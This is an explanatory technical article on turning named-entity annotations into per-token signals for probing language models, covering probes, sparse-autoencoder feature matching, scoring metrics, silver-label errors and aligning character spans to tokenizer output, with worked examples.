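# Turning named-entity annotations into per-token signals for probing language models

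## What an entity token signal is and what it is used for

Named-entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them by the kind of thing they refer to, such as people, places and organisations. It was developed in the 1990s to extract facts from news articles and reports, and decades of work on it have produced a large amount of text with the names already marked. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside language models, now use this text too. A language model computes a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. Researchers can convert the name markings into one number per token, then check whether any of the model's numbers vary with it.

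### Entities, spans and types

CoNLL-2003, a competition for name-finding programs on English and German news text, is a common reference point. In *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder illustrate the task with a sentence about Ekeus, a U.N. official heading for Baghdad. *U.N.* is an organisation, *Ekeus* a person and *Baghdad* a location. Each marked stretch of text is a span, which the annotation records as a start, an end and a type. The types come from a fixed list called the type inventory, which has four entries in CoNLL-2003: person, organisation, location, and a miscellaneous class for all other names, including events and adjectives like *Italian*. A program that finds the spans and assigns the types is an NER system.

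Annotation schemes differ on what counts as an entity. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) also uses four types, and counts named animals and fictional characters as persons and publications as organisations. spaCy, an open-source language-processing library, has eighteen labels. According to *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), these include percentages, sums of money and plain numerals, and the date label covers relative dates. spaCy therefore treats *yesterday* as an entity, while CoNLL-2003 does not. A claim that a model "represents entities" means little unless the reader knows which entity types were used.

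In the sentence *Yesterday the Bank of England sold Barclays Lloyds shares .*, the Bank sells Barclays some shares in Lloyds. The full stop is split off as a separate unit. Under a four-type scheme, the sentence contains three organisations, two of which, Barclays and Lloyds, are adjacent. *England* names a place but is part of a longer name, and Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder note that in such cases the CoNLL-2003 data usually mark only the outermost entity. The lowercase word *of* is also part of a name, but the capitalised *Yesterday* is not.

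| | Yesterday | the | Bank | of | England | sold | Barclays | Lloyds | shares | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | – | – | ORG 1 | ORG 1 | ORG 1 | – | ORG 2 | ORG 3 | – | – |
| Organisation signal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Capital letter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

### From spans to a signal

The row labelled "Organisation signal" is a token signal, which is a list of the values a hypothesis predicts, one for each token. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes. The table treats every word as one token to keep the arithmetic simple, but real models often split a word into several. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, split the names in the CoNLL-2003 test set with the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open research models. The tokenizer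 broke 87% of the names into two or more tokens, with a median of three.

The signal in the table expresses the hypothesis that some quantity in the model is high on every token of an organisation's name and low everywhere else. Other hypotheses about the same three spans give different signals. For example, a quantity that is high only on the last token of each name would follow 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 0. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) labels each token by whether it belongs to the same entity as the token before it. Applied to the ten tokens, that rule gives 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0 0, so both one-word names are labelled 0.

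The hypothesis being tested also depends on which tokens are labelled 0. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a researcher looking for a model's representation of politicians. If the examples labelled 0 are random tokens, very few of them concern people, so something that responds to people in general will look like a politician detector.

### The signal as a probe's target

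A language model computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Each coordinate of the vector is usually called a neuron. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from the activations while the model stays frozen. According to the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), the most common way to link parts of a network to linguistic properties was to run the trained model on annotated text, record its activations, and train such a classifier to predict the annotations. A linear probe multiplies the activation vector h by a vector of learned weights w, adds a constant b, and applies the sigmoid function σ to get a probability, p = σ(w·h + b). If p follows the signal on text that the probe was not trained on, the activations contain information about the signal.

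Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, use such probes to detect hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, in a language model's output. An AI annotator with web search marks the entities in a model's answer, including dates and citations, and checks each one. Every token inside an unsupported entity gets a 1, and every other token gets a 0. Background tokens greatly outnumber entity tokens and are easy to classify, so the researchers weight each entity token ten times as heavily to keep the background from dominating training. They also found the whole span too imprecise a target, since in *born in 2002* perhaps only the last digits are wrong. Their training objective therefore shifts gradually from the score of each token to the highest score within each span.

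Prasad and colleagues divide the same job between two probes. One locates checkable claims, which they call entities, using the same-entity-as-before rule. The other uses the activations across the located span to estimate the probability that the claim is a hallucination. These probes pick out the claims that the model should reconsider, and another pair of probes rewards good retractions and corrections during training. The resulting version of Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, run with the monitoring probes, was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original.

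A probe's success is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the probe may just have memorised that *Barclays* goes with 1. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) checked for this in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* with a control task, which gives each distinct word a random label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tags in the language model BERT, a probe on all 9,984 neurons reached 96.0% accuracy with a selectivity of 14.5 points, while a probe on the 400 most useful neurons reached 95.9% with a selectivity of 31.7 points. The smaller probe had much less room to memorise, so its success is more informative.

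### The signal as a pattern to score against

A researcher can also compare the signal with individual units of the model. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) did this with a signal much like an entity signal, which marks whether a word is inside parentheses, quotes or brackets. They looked for the neuron that best predicted this signal in each of fifteen translation models. The best neurons' F1 scores (a measure of agreement whose maximum is 1) ranged from 0.37 to 0.76, and the second-best neuron in the same model often scored much lower. They also found a neuron for verb tense, with an F1 of 0.56. It was active on present-tense verbs and weakly active on nouns like *videos*, presumably because of the final *s*. Similarly, a neuron that seems to detect entities may be responding to capital letters.

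Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so they are poor candidates for this kind of matching. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) therefore trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of a small language model. An SAE approximates an activation vector x as a sum, x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is its strength at the current token. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero. From a layer of 512 neurons, the researchers extracted dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features, and for a few of these they wrote a program that scored each token for the property they suspected. One feature seemed to respond to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activity correlated with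 the program's signal at 0.74.

Linguistic annotation can replace such a program. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) correlates recurring activation patterns in LLaMA-3 with part-of-speech tags, layer by layer. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) compares the activations of neurons and SAE units across the four classes of an NER dataset. Some neurons and some SAE units had activation distributions that overlapped heavily across classes, so their activity gave little indication of the class, while others separated the classes better.

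A good match between a feature and an entity signal is evidence about how a model organises information, but it does not necessarily mean the feature is the best available detector. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on 113 binary classification tasks and found that adding them to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent gain.

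### The signal as a mask

The remaining use of the signal is to select tokens. To get one vector for a name, a researcher can average the activations at its tokens, Σmᵢzᵢ / Σmᵢ, where zᵢ is the activation vector at token i and the mask mᵢ is 1 inside the name and 0 outside. The mask has to cover one name at a time, because the full organisation signal would average the Bank of England's activations with those of Barclays and Lloyds. For the Bank of England alone, the mask is 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0. Morand and colleagues tested how much of a name such a vector retains by having the model Phi-2 reproduce the name from the vector alone. With vectors from the input layer, before the model has mixed in any context, Phi-2 reproduced 33% of names exactly from the last token's vector and 51% from the average.

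Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, select only the last token of each name. At that position they found SAE features that are active almost exclusively on entities the model can recall facts about, and others that are active almost exclusively on entities it cannot. They then added the direction of an "unknown entity" feature to the activations at the name's last token and at the tokens that close the instruction. A mask that is off by one token would put this intervention in the wrong place. With the intervention, Gemma 2 2B went from sometimes refusing questions about unfamiliar entities to nearly always refusing them.

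### Measuring the match

Suppose a feature is active on exactly the capitalized tokens of the Bank of England sentence, the last row of the table. Compared with the organisation signal, it has four true positives (*Bank*, *England*, *Barclays*, *Lloyds*), one false positive (*Yesterday*), one false negative (*of*) and four true negatives.

Precision is the share of the feature's active tokens that the signal marks 1, here 4/5. Recall is the share of tokens marked 1 on which the feature is active, also 4/5. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.80. Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" for what is in effect precision and "sensitivity" for recall. According to Gurnee and colleagues, high recall with low precision suggests that the unit represents something broader than the signal (all names, say, when the signal marks organisations) or also responds to unrelated things.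 They take high precision with low recall to suggest that it represents something narrower, such as banks only.

These measures need a yes or no at each token, so a graded activation first needs a threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC) doesn't require one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen token marked 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen token marked 0, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

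The correlation of two binary signals, phi, uses all four counts:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁• n₀• n•₁ n•₀)

The first index is the feature (1 for active) and the second is the signal. The four margins under the root are the numbers of tokens where the feature is active, the feature is inactive, the signal is 1 and the signal is 0. In the example, φ = (4×4 − 1×1) / √(5×5×5×5) = 15/25 = 0.60. Phi is the Pearson correlation between two binary lists, also called the Matthews correlation coefficient. Bricken and colleagues' 0.74 is a Pearson correlation between a graded activation and a binary signal.

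Half of the tokens in the example belong to names, far more than is typical. The CoNLL-2003 English test set has about one entity for every eight words. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, 100 of them inside organisation names, and a feature has the same hit rate as before (80% of name tokens) and the same false-alarm rate (20% of the others).

| Measure | Ten-token sentence | 1,000 tokens, 100 in names |
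|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Phi | 0.60 | 0.41 |

AUROC does not change, although more than two thirds of the feature's active tokens now lie outside any organisation name. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, because the feature is right on 80% of the tokens while a detector that never responds is right on 90%. For rare entity types, AUROC reported without precision or F1 can make a feature look much better than it is.

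### Counting tokens or counting names

All of these scores are calculated over tokens, whereas NER researchers normally evaluate whole names. Under the CoNLL-2003 rules, a predicted entity is correct only if it matches the annotated one exactly, and precision and recall are shares of whole entities. The capital-letter feature's score drops from 0.80 to zero under these rules because none of its unbroken runs of active tokens (*Yesterday*, *Bank*, *England* and *Barclays Lloyds*) is an entity in the annotation.

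Even a feature that reproduced the organisation signal perfectly would score badly at span level. Its runs are *Bank of England* and *Barclays Lloyds*, so one of two predictions is correct and one of three entities is found, which gives an F1 of 0.40. This happens because the signal doesn't mark the boundary between adjacent names. BIO and related encodings do mark it. Token-level scores can show whether activations differ inside and outside names, though they count *Bank of England* three times and *Barclays* once. Span-level scores are needed to support a claim that a model represents where names begin and end.

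Obeso and colleagues train a linear probe on tokens and evaluate it on entities, giving each entity the highest score among its tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probe reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Both AUCs measure how well each method ranks fabricated entities above genuine ones. They exclude background tokens, so they don't measure how well the probe finds entities in running text.

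Anyone who builds an entity token signal has to decide:

- whether the spans come from human annotators or from an NER system;
- how to carry them over to the model's own tokens;
- which encoding turns spans into labels;
- which tokens of each name to score;
- which entity types to use, and how fine;
- what to do with a name inside a name, like *England*;
- which comparisons would expose a match that rests on capital letters or name-like spelling.

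## Getting the spans: hand-annotated corpora and automatic NER output

Gold labels are ones that people have made or checked, while silver labels are the unchecked output of an automatic system. Gold labels are usually more accurate, but they exist only for certain texts. A tagger (an NER system) can produce silver labels for any text with little effort, so researchers who want to score thousands of features over millions of tokens often rely on them. Errors in the labels lower the score of a feature that tracks entities perfectly, and they can raise the score of a feature that tracks something else.

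### Hand-annotated corpora

The English part of CoNLL-2003 consists of Reuters news stories from the 1990s. *CleanCoNLL* (Rücker and Akbik, 2023) counts 35,089 entities in its 20,744 sentences: 30% locations, 29% people, 27% organisations and 14% miscellaneous. The organisers released only the annotations, so users get the text from the Reuters corpus, which is free for research, and merge the two with a script.

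OntoNotes 5 is about three times as large, with roughly 104,000 English entities according to *ToMMeR* (Morand, Tomeh and colleagues, 2025). It covers news, conversation and web text, and spaCy uses its eighteen entity types. The Linguistic Data Consortium distributes it under its own user agreement.

Other corpora come with fewer restrictions. *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 datasets in 22 languages, about three million tokens. Its Creative Commons licence lets anyone share the annotations, which mark only people, organisations and locations. *OpenNER 1.0* (2024) collects 36 open corpora in 52 languages in a standard format.

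When two people label the same text for Universal NER, the F1 between them averages 0.741. Agreement varies by entity type, and on the Korean test set it is 0.945 for people but 0.443 for organisations. Blevins and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to names like *the White House*, which is an organisation when it announces a policy and a location when a meeting takes place there. A low score for an "organisation" feature may therefore reflect an unclear category as much as a poor feature.

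### Errors in gold labels

Rücker and Akbik corrected 7.0% of the labels in English CoNLL-2003, and 9.4% in its test set. They linked names to Wikipedia articles and used each article's category to check the type. This exposed errors like *William Hill*, a company originally labelled as a person. To find more, they divided the corpus's distinct names into 20 batches. For each batch, they trained a tagger on the sentences without any of that batch's names, then ran it on the rest, so that it could not repeat labels it had memorised for those names. In the first round, the tagger disagreed with the annotation 1,020 times, and about half of the disagreements led to a correction.

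In a subset of 5,885 CoNLL-2003 training sentences, *NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) found that 74% of the original annotators' errors had the right boundaries but the wrong type. Only about a quarter of the errors change which tokens count as part of an entity, so a signal for "any entity" is cleaner than the 7% figure suggests. A signal for locations is noisier because the original annotators were inconsistent in labeling sports teams referred to by the name of their country or city.

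These annotation errors also distort error analysis. Rücker and Akbik examined 100 apparent errors by a strong tagger on the original corpus and judged that the tagger was right and the annotation wrong in 47 of them. With the corrected labels, the number fell to 6. They did both the relabelling and the judging, so outside judges might get somewhat different numbers. Still, when a feature does not match a gold label, it is worth reading the sentence before concluding that the feature is wrong.

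CoNLL-2003's label error rate is not unusually high. Merdjanovska and colleagues cite estimates of about 8% label error for an earlier release of OntoNotes and 18% for WNUT-17, a corpus of social media text.

### Taggers and large language models

Stanza and Flair, like spaCy, are free software libraries with trained taggers. The table gives their span-level F1, in percent, and that of large language models (LLMs) prompted to do the same job.

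| Labeller | CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy, transformer-based | 91.6 | 90.2 |
| Stanza | 92.1 | 88.8 |
| Flair | 92.8 | – |
| FLERT, a transformer-based method from Flair's developers | 93.9 | – |
| Open-weight LLMs, prompted | 75.1–85.0 | 60.7–70.8 |

Both spaCy figures come from its developer, Explosion. The OntoNotes figure is from the model card for *en_core_web_trf*, which lists 90.1% precision and 90.3% recall, and the CoNLL figure is from a separate comparison. spaCy's large model without a transformer reaches only 85.4% on the OntoNotes development set. The Stanza scores are from Stanford NLP's *NER Models*, and the Flair and FLERT scores are from Rücker and Akbik. With corrected labels for both training and testing, Flair rises to 94.2% and FLERT to 97.0%, so annotation errors caused part of the apparent shortfall of good taggers.

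All of these taggers were trained on data from the same corpus as the test. Babl, Hennen and colleagues (2025), in *Random Splitting Negatively Impacts NER Evaluation*, point out that standard test sets share names with the training data, which can make a tagger look better than it would on new names. Taggers can do much worse on unfamiliar text. Moncla and Zeghidi (2025), in *Token and Span Classification for Entity Recognition in French Historical Encyclopedias*, trained a spaCy tagger on 18th-century encyclopedia entries and measured a precision of 77.5% and a recall of 33.4%. Precision and recall were 93.3% and 50.3% for place names, and 18.8% and 10.9% for miscellaneous names. Recall was low partly because this spaCy component cannot output nested entities. CamemBERT, a French transformer model trained on the same entries with labels that allow nesting, reached about 90% precision and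 92% recall.

The LLM figures come from *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik, 2026), which tests gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B with several prompting methods. LLMs have improved quickly at this task. GPT-3.5 scored 54.4% on the CoNLL subset in *NoiseBench*, and the best result on that subset is now 85.0%.

Many of the remaining errors concern what should count as an entity. Blevins and colleagues gave three LLMs from 2025 the same guidelines as their human annotators, without tuning the prompt. The best, Claude Sonnet 4, reached an average F1 of 0.497 against the human annotations. On one English dataset, people marked 682 entities and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262, apparently because it included generic references to organisations. On Hebrew and Korean, all three models marked 30–60% fewer entities than people.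 Newer models and better prompts may well score higher.

Pile-NER is the best-known large set of LLM-generated entity labels. GPT-3.5 marked the entities in 45,889 passages from The Pile, an open collection of text for training language models, and gave each entity a fine-grained type. The dataset covers much more than news, and it suits the Pythia models because they were trained on The Pile. According to Morand and colleagues, the annotation is incomplete and leaves out nested entities.

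### Silver labels in interpretability research

In an early example of automatic labeling, Bau and colleagues ran spaCy over United Nations documents to get the labels for their verb-tense neuron. The neuron's F1 was 0.56, and tagging errors probably explain little of the gap between that and a perfect score, since spaCy's part-of-speech tags distinguish past from present verbs and Explosion reports 97.2% accuracy for the tagger in version 2, which dates from about the same period.

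They also had evidence that did not depend on spaCy. The tense neuron's activations correlated with those of neurons in separately trained models. The correlation reached 0.66 for another English–Arabic model and −0.69 for an English–French one (the sign is arbitrary). In models trained only to reproduce English sentences, the strongest correlation was −0.33. The calculation uses no labels, so mistakes in the tense labels cannot have produced this pattern.

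More recent studies get their labels from LLMs. Morand and colleagues trained their probe, ToMMeR, on the span boundaries in Pile-NER, which GPT-3.5 annotated. Because GPT-3.5 had missed some entities, they added the probe's own detections to the labels and continued training. This fills gaps, but it can also turn the probe's mistakes into training labels. Obeso and colleagues also used silver labels, produced by an AI annotator, for their hallucination probes.

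### What random label errors do to a score

If 1,000 of a text's 10,000 tokens belong to entities, a tagger with token-level precision and recall of 0.9 marks 1,000 tokens, 900 of them correctly. It misses 100 entity tokens and wrongly marks 100 non-entity tokens.

Now suppose that a feature is active on exactly the 1,000 true entity tokens. Against the tagger's labels, this perfect feature has 900 true positives, 100 false positives, 100 false negatives and 8,900 true negatives. Its F1 is 0.90, and its correlation with the labels is

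φ = (900 × 8,900 − 100 × 100) / √(1,000 × 9,000 × 1,000 × 9,000) = 0.889

When a tagger's output serves as the labels, a feature that fires exactly on the true entities gets the same F1 as the tagger does when scored against those entities. Scoring the feature against the tagger only swaps precision and recall, which F1 treats alike. If the tagger's F1 is 0.90, this perfect feature also scores 0.90, but a feature that reproduced the tagger's output, mistakes included, would score 1.00.

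The effect on imperfect features is easy to calculate if the errors are random, which here means that they are unrelated to the feature's activity, both among true entity tokens and among the rest. In that case

φ(feature, silver labels) = φ(feature, truth) × φ(truth, silver labels)

For example, a feature that is active on 80% of entity tokens and 2% of other tokens has a true φ of 0.787. Against the silver labels, its φ is 0.787 × 0.889 = 0.700, and its F1 drops from 0.81 to 0.73. Every feature's φ shrinks by the same factor, so ranking features by φ gives the same order, and dividing by 0.889 recovers the true value.

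### When the errors follow a pattern

Suppose that in the same text, 900 of the 1,000 entity tokens and 180 of the 9,000 other tokens have a capital letter. A feature that responds only to capital letters is then active on 1,080 tokens and has an F1 of 0.87 against the true entity labels.

If the tagger's errors are random, it misses 10% of the capitalized entity tokens and 10% of the lowercase ones, and only 2 of its 100 false positives have a capital letter. If it instead misses exactly the 100 lowercase entity tokens and wrongly marks 100 capitalized tokens that are not names, its precision and recall are still 0.9.

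| Labels | Entity feature, F1 | Entity feature, φ | Capital-letter feature, F1 | Capital-letter feature, φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Silver, random errors | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Silver, errors that follow capitals | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In the last row, the capital-letter feature scores higher than the perfect entity feature. How far the scores move depends on the text. Ordinary prose has more capitalized words that are not names, mainly at the start of sentences. With 450 of them instead of 180, the capital-letter feature's score rises from 0.69 under random errors to 0.85 under patterned ones, which is still below the entity feature's score but closes most of the gap. You can't tell from a tagger's published F1 which row applies. Patterned errors are a realistic worry, since taggers lose much of their accuracy on text without capitals.

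Real label errors seem to follow patterns. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska and colleagues collected six error-prone versions of the labels for the same CoNLL sentences. The amount of error in each version is 100 minus its entity-level F1 against the corrected labels.

| Source of the labels | Error | Missed entities | False entities | Wrong type | Wrong boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CoNLL annotators | 5.5% | 10% | 3% | 74% | 13% |
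| Crowd workers, best available answer | 15.3% | 60% | 9% | 17% | 15% |
| Matching against lists of known names | 31.3% | 65% | 11% | 13% | 11% |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 62% | 10% | 16% | 12% |
| Rules, lists and other taggers combined | 40.4% | 17% | 35% | 36% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 23% | 45% | 28% | 4% |

The last four columns divide up each source's errors. For each version, the researchers made a simulated one by corrupting the clean labels at random, changing each type into each other type about as often as in the real version. They trained a tagger on every set and tested it on clean labels. The tagger reached an F1 of 89.8 after training on the original annotators' errors, 93.7 on simulated errors and 94.0 on clean labels. Averaged over the six sources, the real errors lowered F1 by 2.5 points more than the simulated ones, although the simulated errors lowered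 it more for the combination of rules and lists.

In longer training runs with simulated errors, the tagger at first matched the clean labels better than the corrupted labels it was learning from, and memorised the errors only later. With real errors, it fitted the wrong labels from the start. The researchers attribute this difference to regularities in real errors that a model can learn.

A probe trained on silver labels can have the same problem. Merdjanovska and colleagues (2026) trained small taggers on an LLM's labels, and the taggers' F1 scores ended up within about three points of the LLM's own. On OntoNotes, the LLM scored 66.2, a tagger trained on its labels scored 65.5, and the same tagger trained on clean labels scored 82.0. A linear probe on frozen activations has less capacity to learn labeling mistakes than these taggers, which adjusted all their weights during training. But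 the probe can still learn the mistakes if the activations encode the features they depend on, such as capitalization. Testing the probe on silver labels from the same source would then count those mistakes as correct.

The pattern of errors can change with the prompt. When Merdjanovska and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a basic prompt for labeling the CoNLL sentences, 43% of its errors were false entities. With a more elaborate method, half of its errors were wrong entity types. Auditing one set of LLM labels is therefore of little use for judging a set made with another prompt.

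### Auditing silver labels

An audit should begin with a hand-checked random sample of the text that the study will use. Checking a random sample of the tagger's spans in context gives an estimate of precision. If 180 of 200 spans are correct, estimated precision is 0.90, with a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. To estimate recall, someone has to read whole passages and mark the entities without seeing the tagger's output, because a reader who sees it may overlook the same names that the tagger missed. In text with as many names as CoNLL-2003, finding 200 entities requires reading about 1,600 words.

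Precision and recall should be calculated separately for each entity type. A sample of 200 entities with the CoNLL mix contains only about 54 organisations, so rare types require checking more entities. The estimates also have to match the signal. If a tagger marks *the Bank of England* where the annotation has *Bank of England*, the span counts as wrong, but three of its four tokens are right. Similarly, a wrong type doesn't affect an "any entity" signal.

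Recording whether each mistagged token is capitalized and whether the name is familiar can also help distinguish random errors from patterned ones. In the worked example, a tagger with random errors misses 10% of the lowercase entity tokens and a tagger with patterned errors misses all of them, so even a small sample would distinguish them. If the errors look random, dividing φ by the factor calculated above is a reasonable correction. If they follow a pattern, no single factor will work, and the features under study need to be rescored on hand-checked text.

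Running another tagger over the same text is an easy way to find errors. Stanford NLP describes how to run several Stanza models in one pipeline. If two taggers each miss 10% of entity tokens independently, both miss only 1%. If they make the same mistakes, they miss the same 10% and agree perfectly, so comparing them reveals no errors. Shared mistakes are likely when both taggers were trained on the same corpus, as spaCy's English model and Stanza's eighteen-type English model were. A more informative check is to score the features against each tagger's labels and see whether the best feature changes, which would mean that the ranking depends on the tagger.

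An LLM can also check the annotations. *FiNERweb* (2025) includes a prompt that asks the LLM to list missing, extra and wrong annotations and to rate faithfulness and completeness. *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026) compared LLM judges with human annotators on 500 Luxembourgish sentences and found systematic biases by entity type. Every model did best, or nearly so, on sentences with dates. An LLM judge is therefore better suited to choosing sentences for human review than to estimating precision for each entity type.

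A tagger's confidence is a poor guide to the mistakes it makes consistently, which are the ones most likely to mislead a comparison of features. Many researchers would also filter by confidence, keeping only the labels to which a tagger gives a high probability. Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Token-Level Metrics for Detecting Incorrect Gold Annotations in Named Entity Recognition*, tested fifteen such measures on the *NoiseBench* labels, using F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision. The best measure scored 0.91 at finding wrong labels among tokens that were labelled "no entity" but that a tagger trained on those labels still predicted to be entities. No measure scored above 0.48 at finding wrong entity labels that the tagger had already learned to reproduce.

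Automatic correction works best when the original labels are bad. Replacing suspect labels with the tagger's predictions reduced the error in most of the automatically labelled and crowdsourced sets. In the original CoNLL annotation, it raised the error from 5.5% to 5.7% or 6.3%, depending on which labels were replaced, because the tagger is often wrong when it disagrees with good labels.

Filtering also changes which names remain. A tagger tends to be confident about typical-looking names, so the filter removes unusual ones, along with ordinary words that resemble names. Suppose it removes the 100 lowercase entity tokens and the 180 capitalized non-name tokens in the worked example. Even if the labels on the remaining 9,720 tokens were all correct, the entity feature and the capital-letter feature would both score 1.00 on them. The two features differ only on the 280 discarded tokens, so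 those are the tokens most worth labelling by hand.

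## Aligning entity spans to a language model's tokens

NER corpora and taggers label words, but language models process tokens. In an example from *Fast tokenizers’ special powers*, part of a Hugging Face course, BERT's tokenizer splits *Sylvain* into four tokens (*S*, *yl*, *va* and *in*), so a single "person" label has to cover all four.

Spaces and punctuation cause further mismatches. In many vocabularies, a word's first token includes the space before it. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) divides such a vocabulary into tokens that begin with a space, which start a word, and tokens that don't, which continue one. This rule has exceptions, because a word at the start of a document or after an opening bracket has no space before it. Tools also split text into words differently. Hugging Face points out that a tokenizer that splits only on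 spaces treats *I'll* as one word, while a tokenizer that also splits on punctuation treats it as two. Matching the seventh word of an annotation to the seventh word of a tokenizer's output is therefore unreliable, and matching character positions is safer.

### Matching by character position

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one string and give exactly that string to both the tagger and the language model.
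2. Record each entity as a pair of character positions (a, b), where a is the position of its first character and b is the position just after its last.
3. Get the same kind of pair (s, e) for every token. Many tokenizers return these pairs, or offsets, on request.
4. Mark a token 1 if its characters overlap an entity's, which is the case when s < b and e > a.

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) uses this overlap test to match Llama-3-8B's tokens to words with part-of-speech labels.

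In the Bank of England sentence, *Barclays* occupies positions (35, 43). Suppose the tokenizer splits it into *Bar*, with the space before it, and *clays*. Their offsets are (34, 38) and (38, 43), and both overlap the entity. The next token, *Lloyds* with its space, has offsets (43, 50), so it starts where *Barclays* ends and doesn't overlap it. If the test used ≤ instead of <, it would count *Lloyds* as part of *Barclays* and *sold* as part of *Bank of England*.

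```
for each entity (a, b):
    move a and b inward past any spaces at its edges

for each token i with offsets (s, e):
    if s == e:                        # special token, no text
        signal[i] = IGNORE
    else:
        signal[i] = 1 if any entity has s < b and e > a, else 0
        continues[i] = 1 if s > 0 and text[s-1] and text[s]
                       are both letters or digits, else 0

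for each entity that the context boundary cuts:
    signal[i] = IGNORE for every token i that overlaps it
```

The `continues` list records whether each token continues a word, for use in a later check. After running the code, printing some entities next to the tokens marked 1 can reveal alignment errors. If an entity has no tokens, usually either the two tools received different strings or one counts characters and the other counts bytes.

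The original string is often the hardest part to get. Hugging Face's course chapter *Token classification* shows that CoNLL-2003 comes as lists of words, with *Germany* and *'s* as separate items. Joining them with a space gives *Germany 's*, which is unusual in ordinary text and may produce different tokens from *Germany's*. spaCy's *Doc* reference page lists a flag for documents whose original spacing is unknown. When a corpus has this problem, a researcher has to restore normal spacing and record the entities' new positions. Changing the case also changes the tokens. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits *Hawaii* into two tokens but *hawaii* into four.

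### Rules for awkward cases

spaCy has three ways to handle tokens that lie only partly inside an entity. "Strict" rejects an entity whose ends don't coincide with token boundaries, "contract" keeps only the tokens entirely inside the entity, and "expand" keeps every token that the entity at least partly covers. If offsets include leading spaces, *Bank* runs from 13 to 18 while the entity starts at 14. Strict matching then loses all of *Bank of England*, and contracting loses *Bank*. The overlap test is equivalent to expanding, so it keeps all three tokens. But it also marks tokens with just one character inside an entity. If such tokens are common, they should get IGNORE.

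Possessives and hyphens need a consistent rule. In CoNLL-2003, *Germany* is a location and the *'s* after it is outside the entity. If another source of spans includes the *'s*, it is simplest to trim it. A corpus that labels whole words has to give *London-based* a single label, although the tokenizer may split it into *London*, a hyphen and *based*. Copying the word's label to all its tokens would make *based* part of an entity, and a feature that correctly ignores *based* would lose recall. Character spans can mark only *London*.

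Special tokens, such as the markers that BERT's tokenizer adds at the start and end of a text, have offsets (0, 0). They contain no text, so counting them as true negatives would inflate the score. Hugging Face gives them the label −100, which the training code ignores.

A model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, so a long document may be cut in the middle of a name. If the context ends after *Bank of* in *Bank of England*, *of* looks like the last token of the name. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by excluding inputs longer than 500 tokens. Another option is to split long documents into overlapping windows and count each token only once.

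### Scoring a word that has several pieces

There are four common ways to score a split word: label all its pieces, label only the first, label only the last, or average the activations over the pieces and score the word once. The choice affects the results even in the example sentence. If *Barclays* becomes *Bar* and *clays* and every other word remains one token, the capital-letter feature from the first section is active on *Bar* but not on *clays*.

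| Rule | Units scored | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| All pieces | 11 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.73 |
| First piece | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Last piece | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Average, threshold below 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
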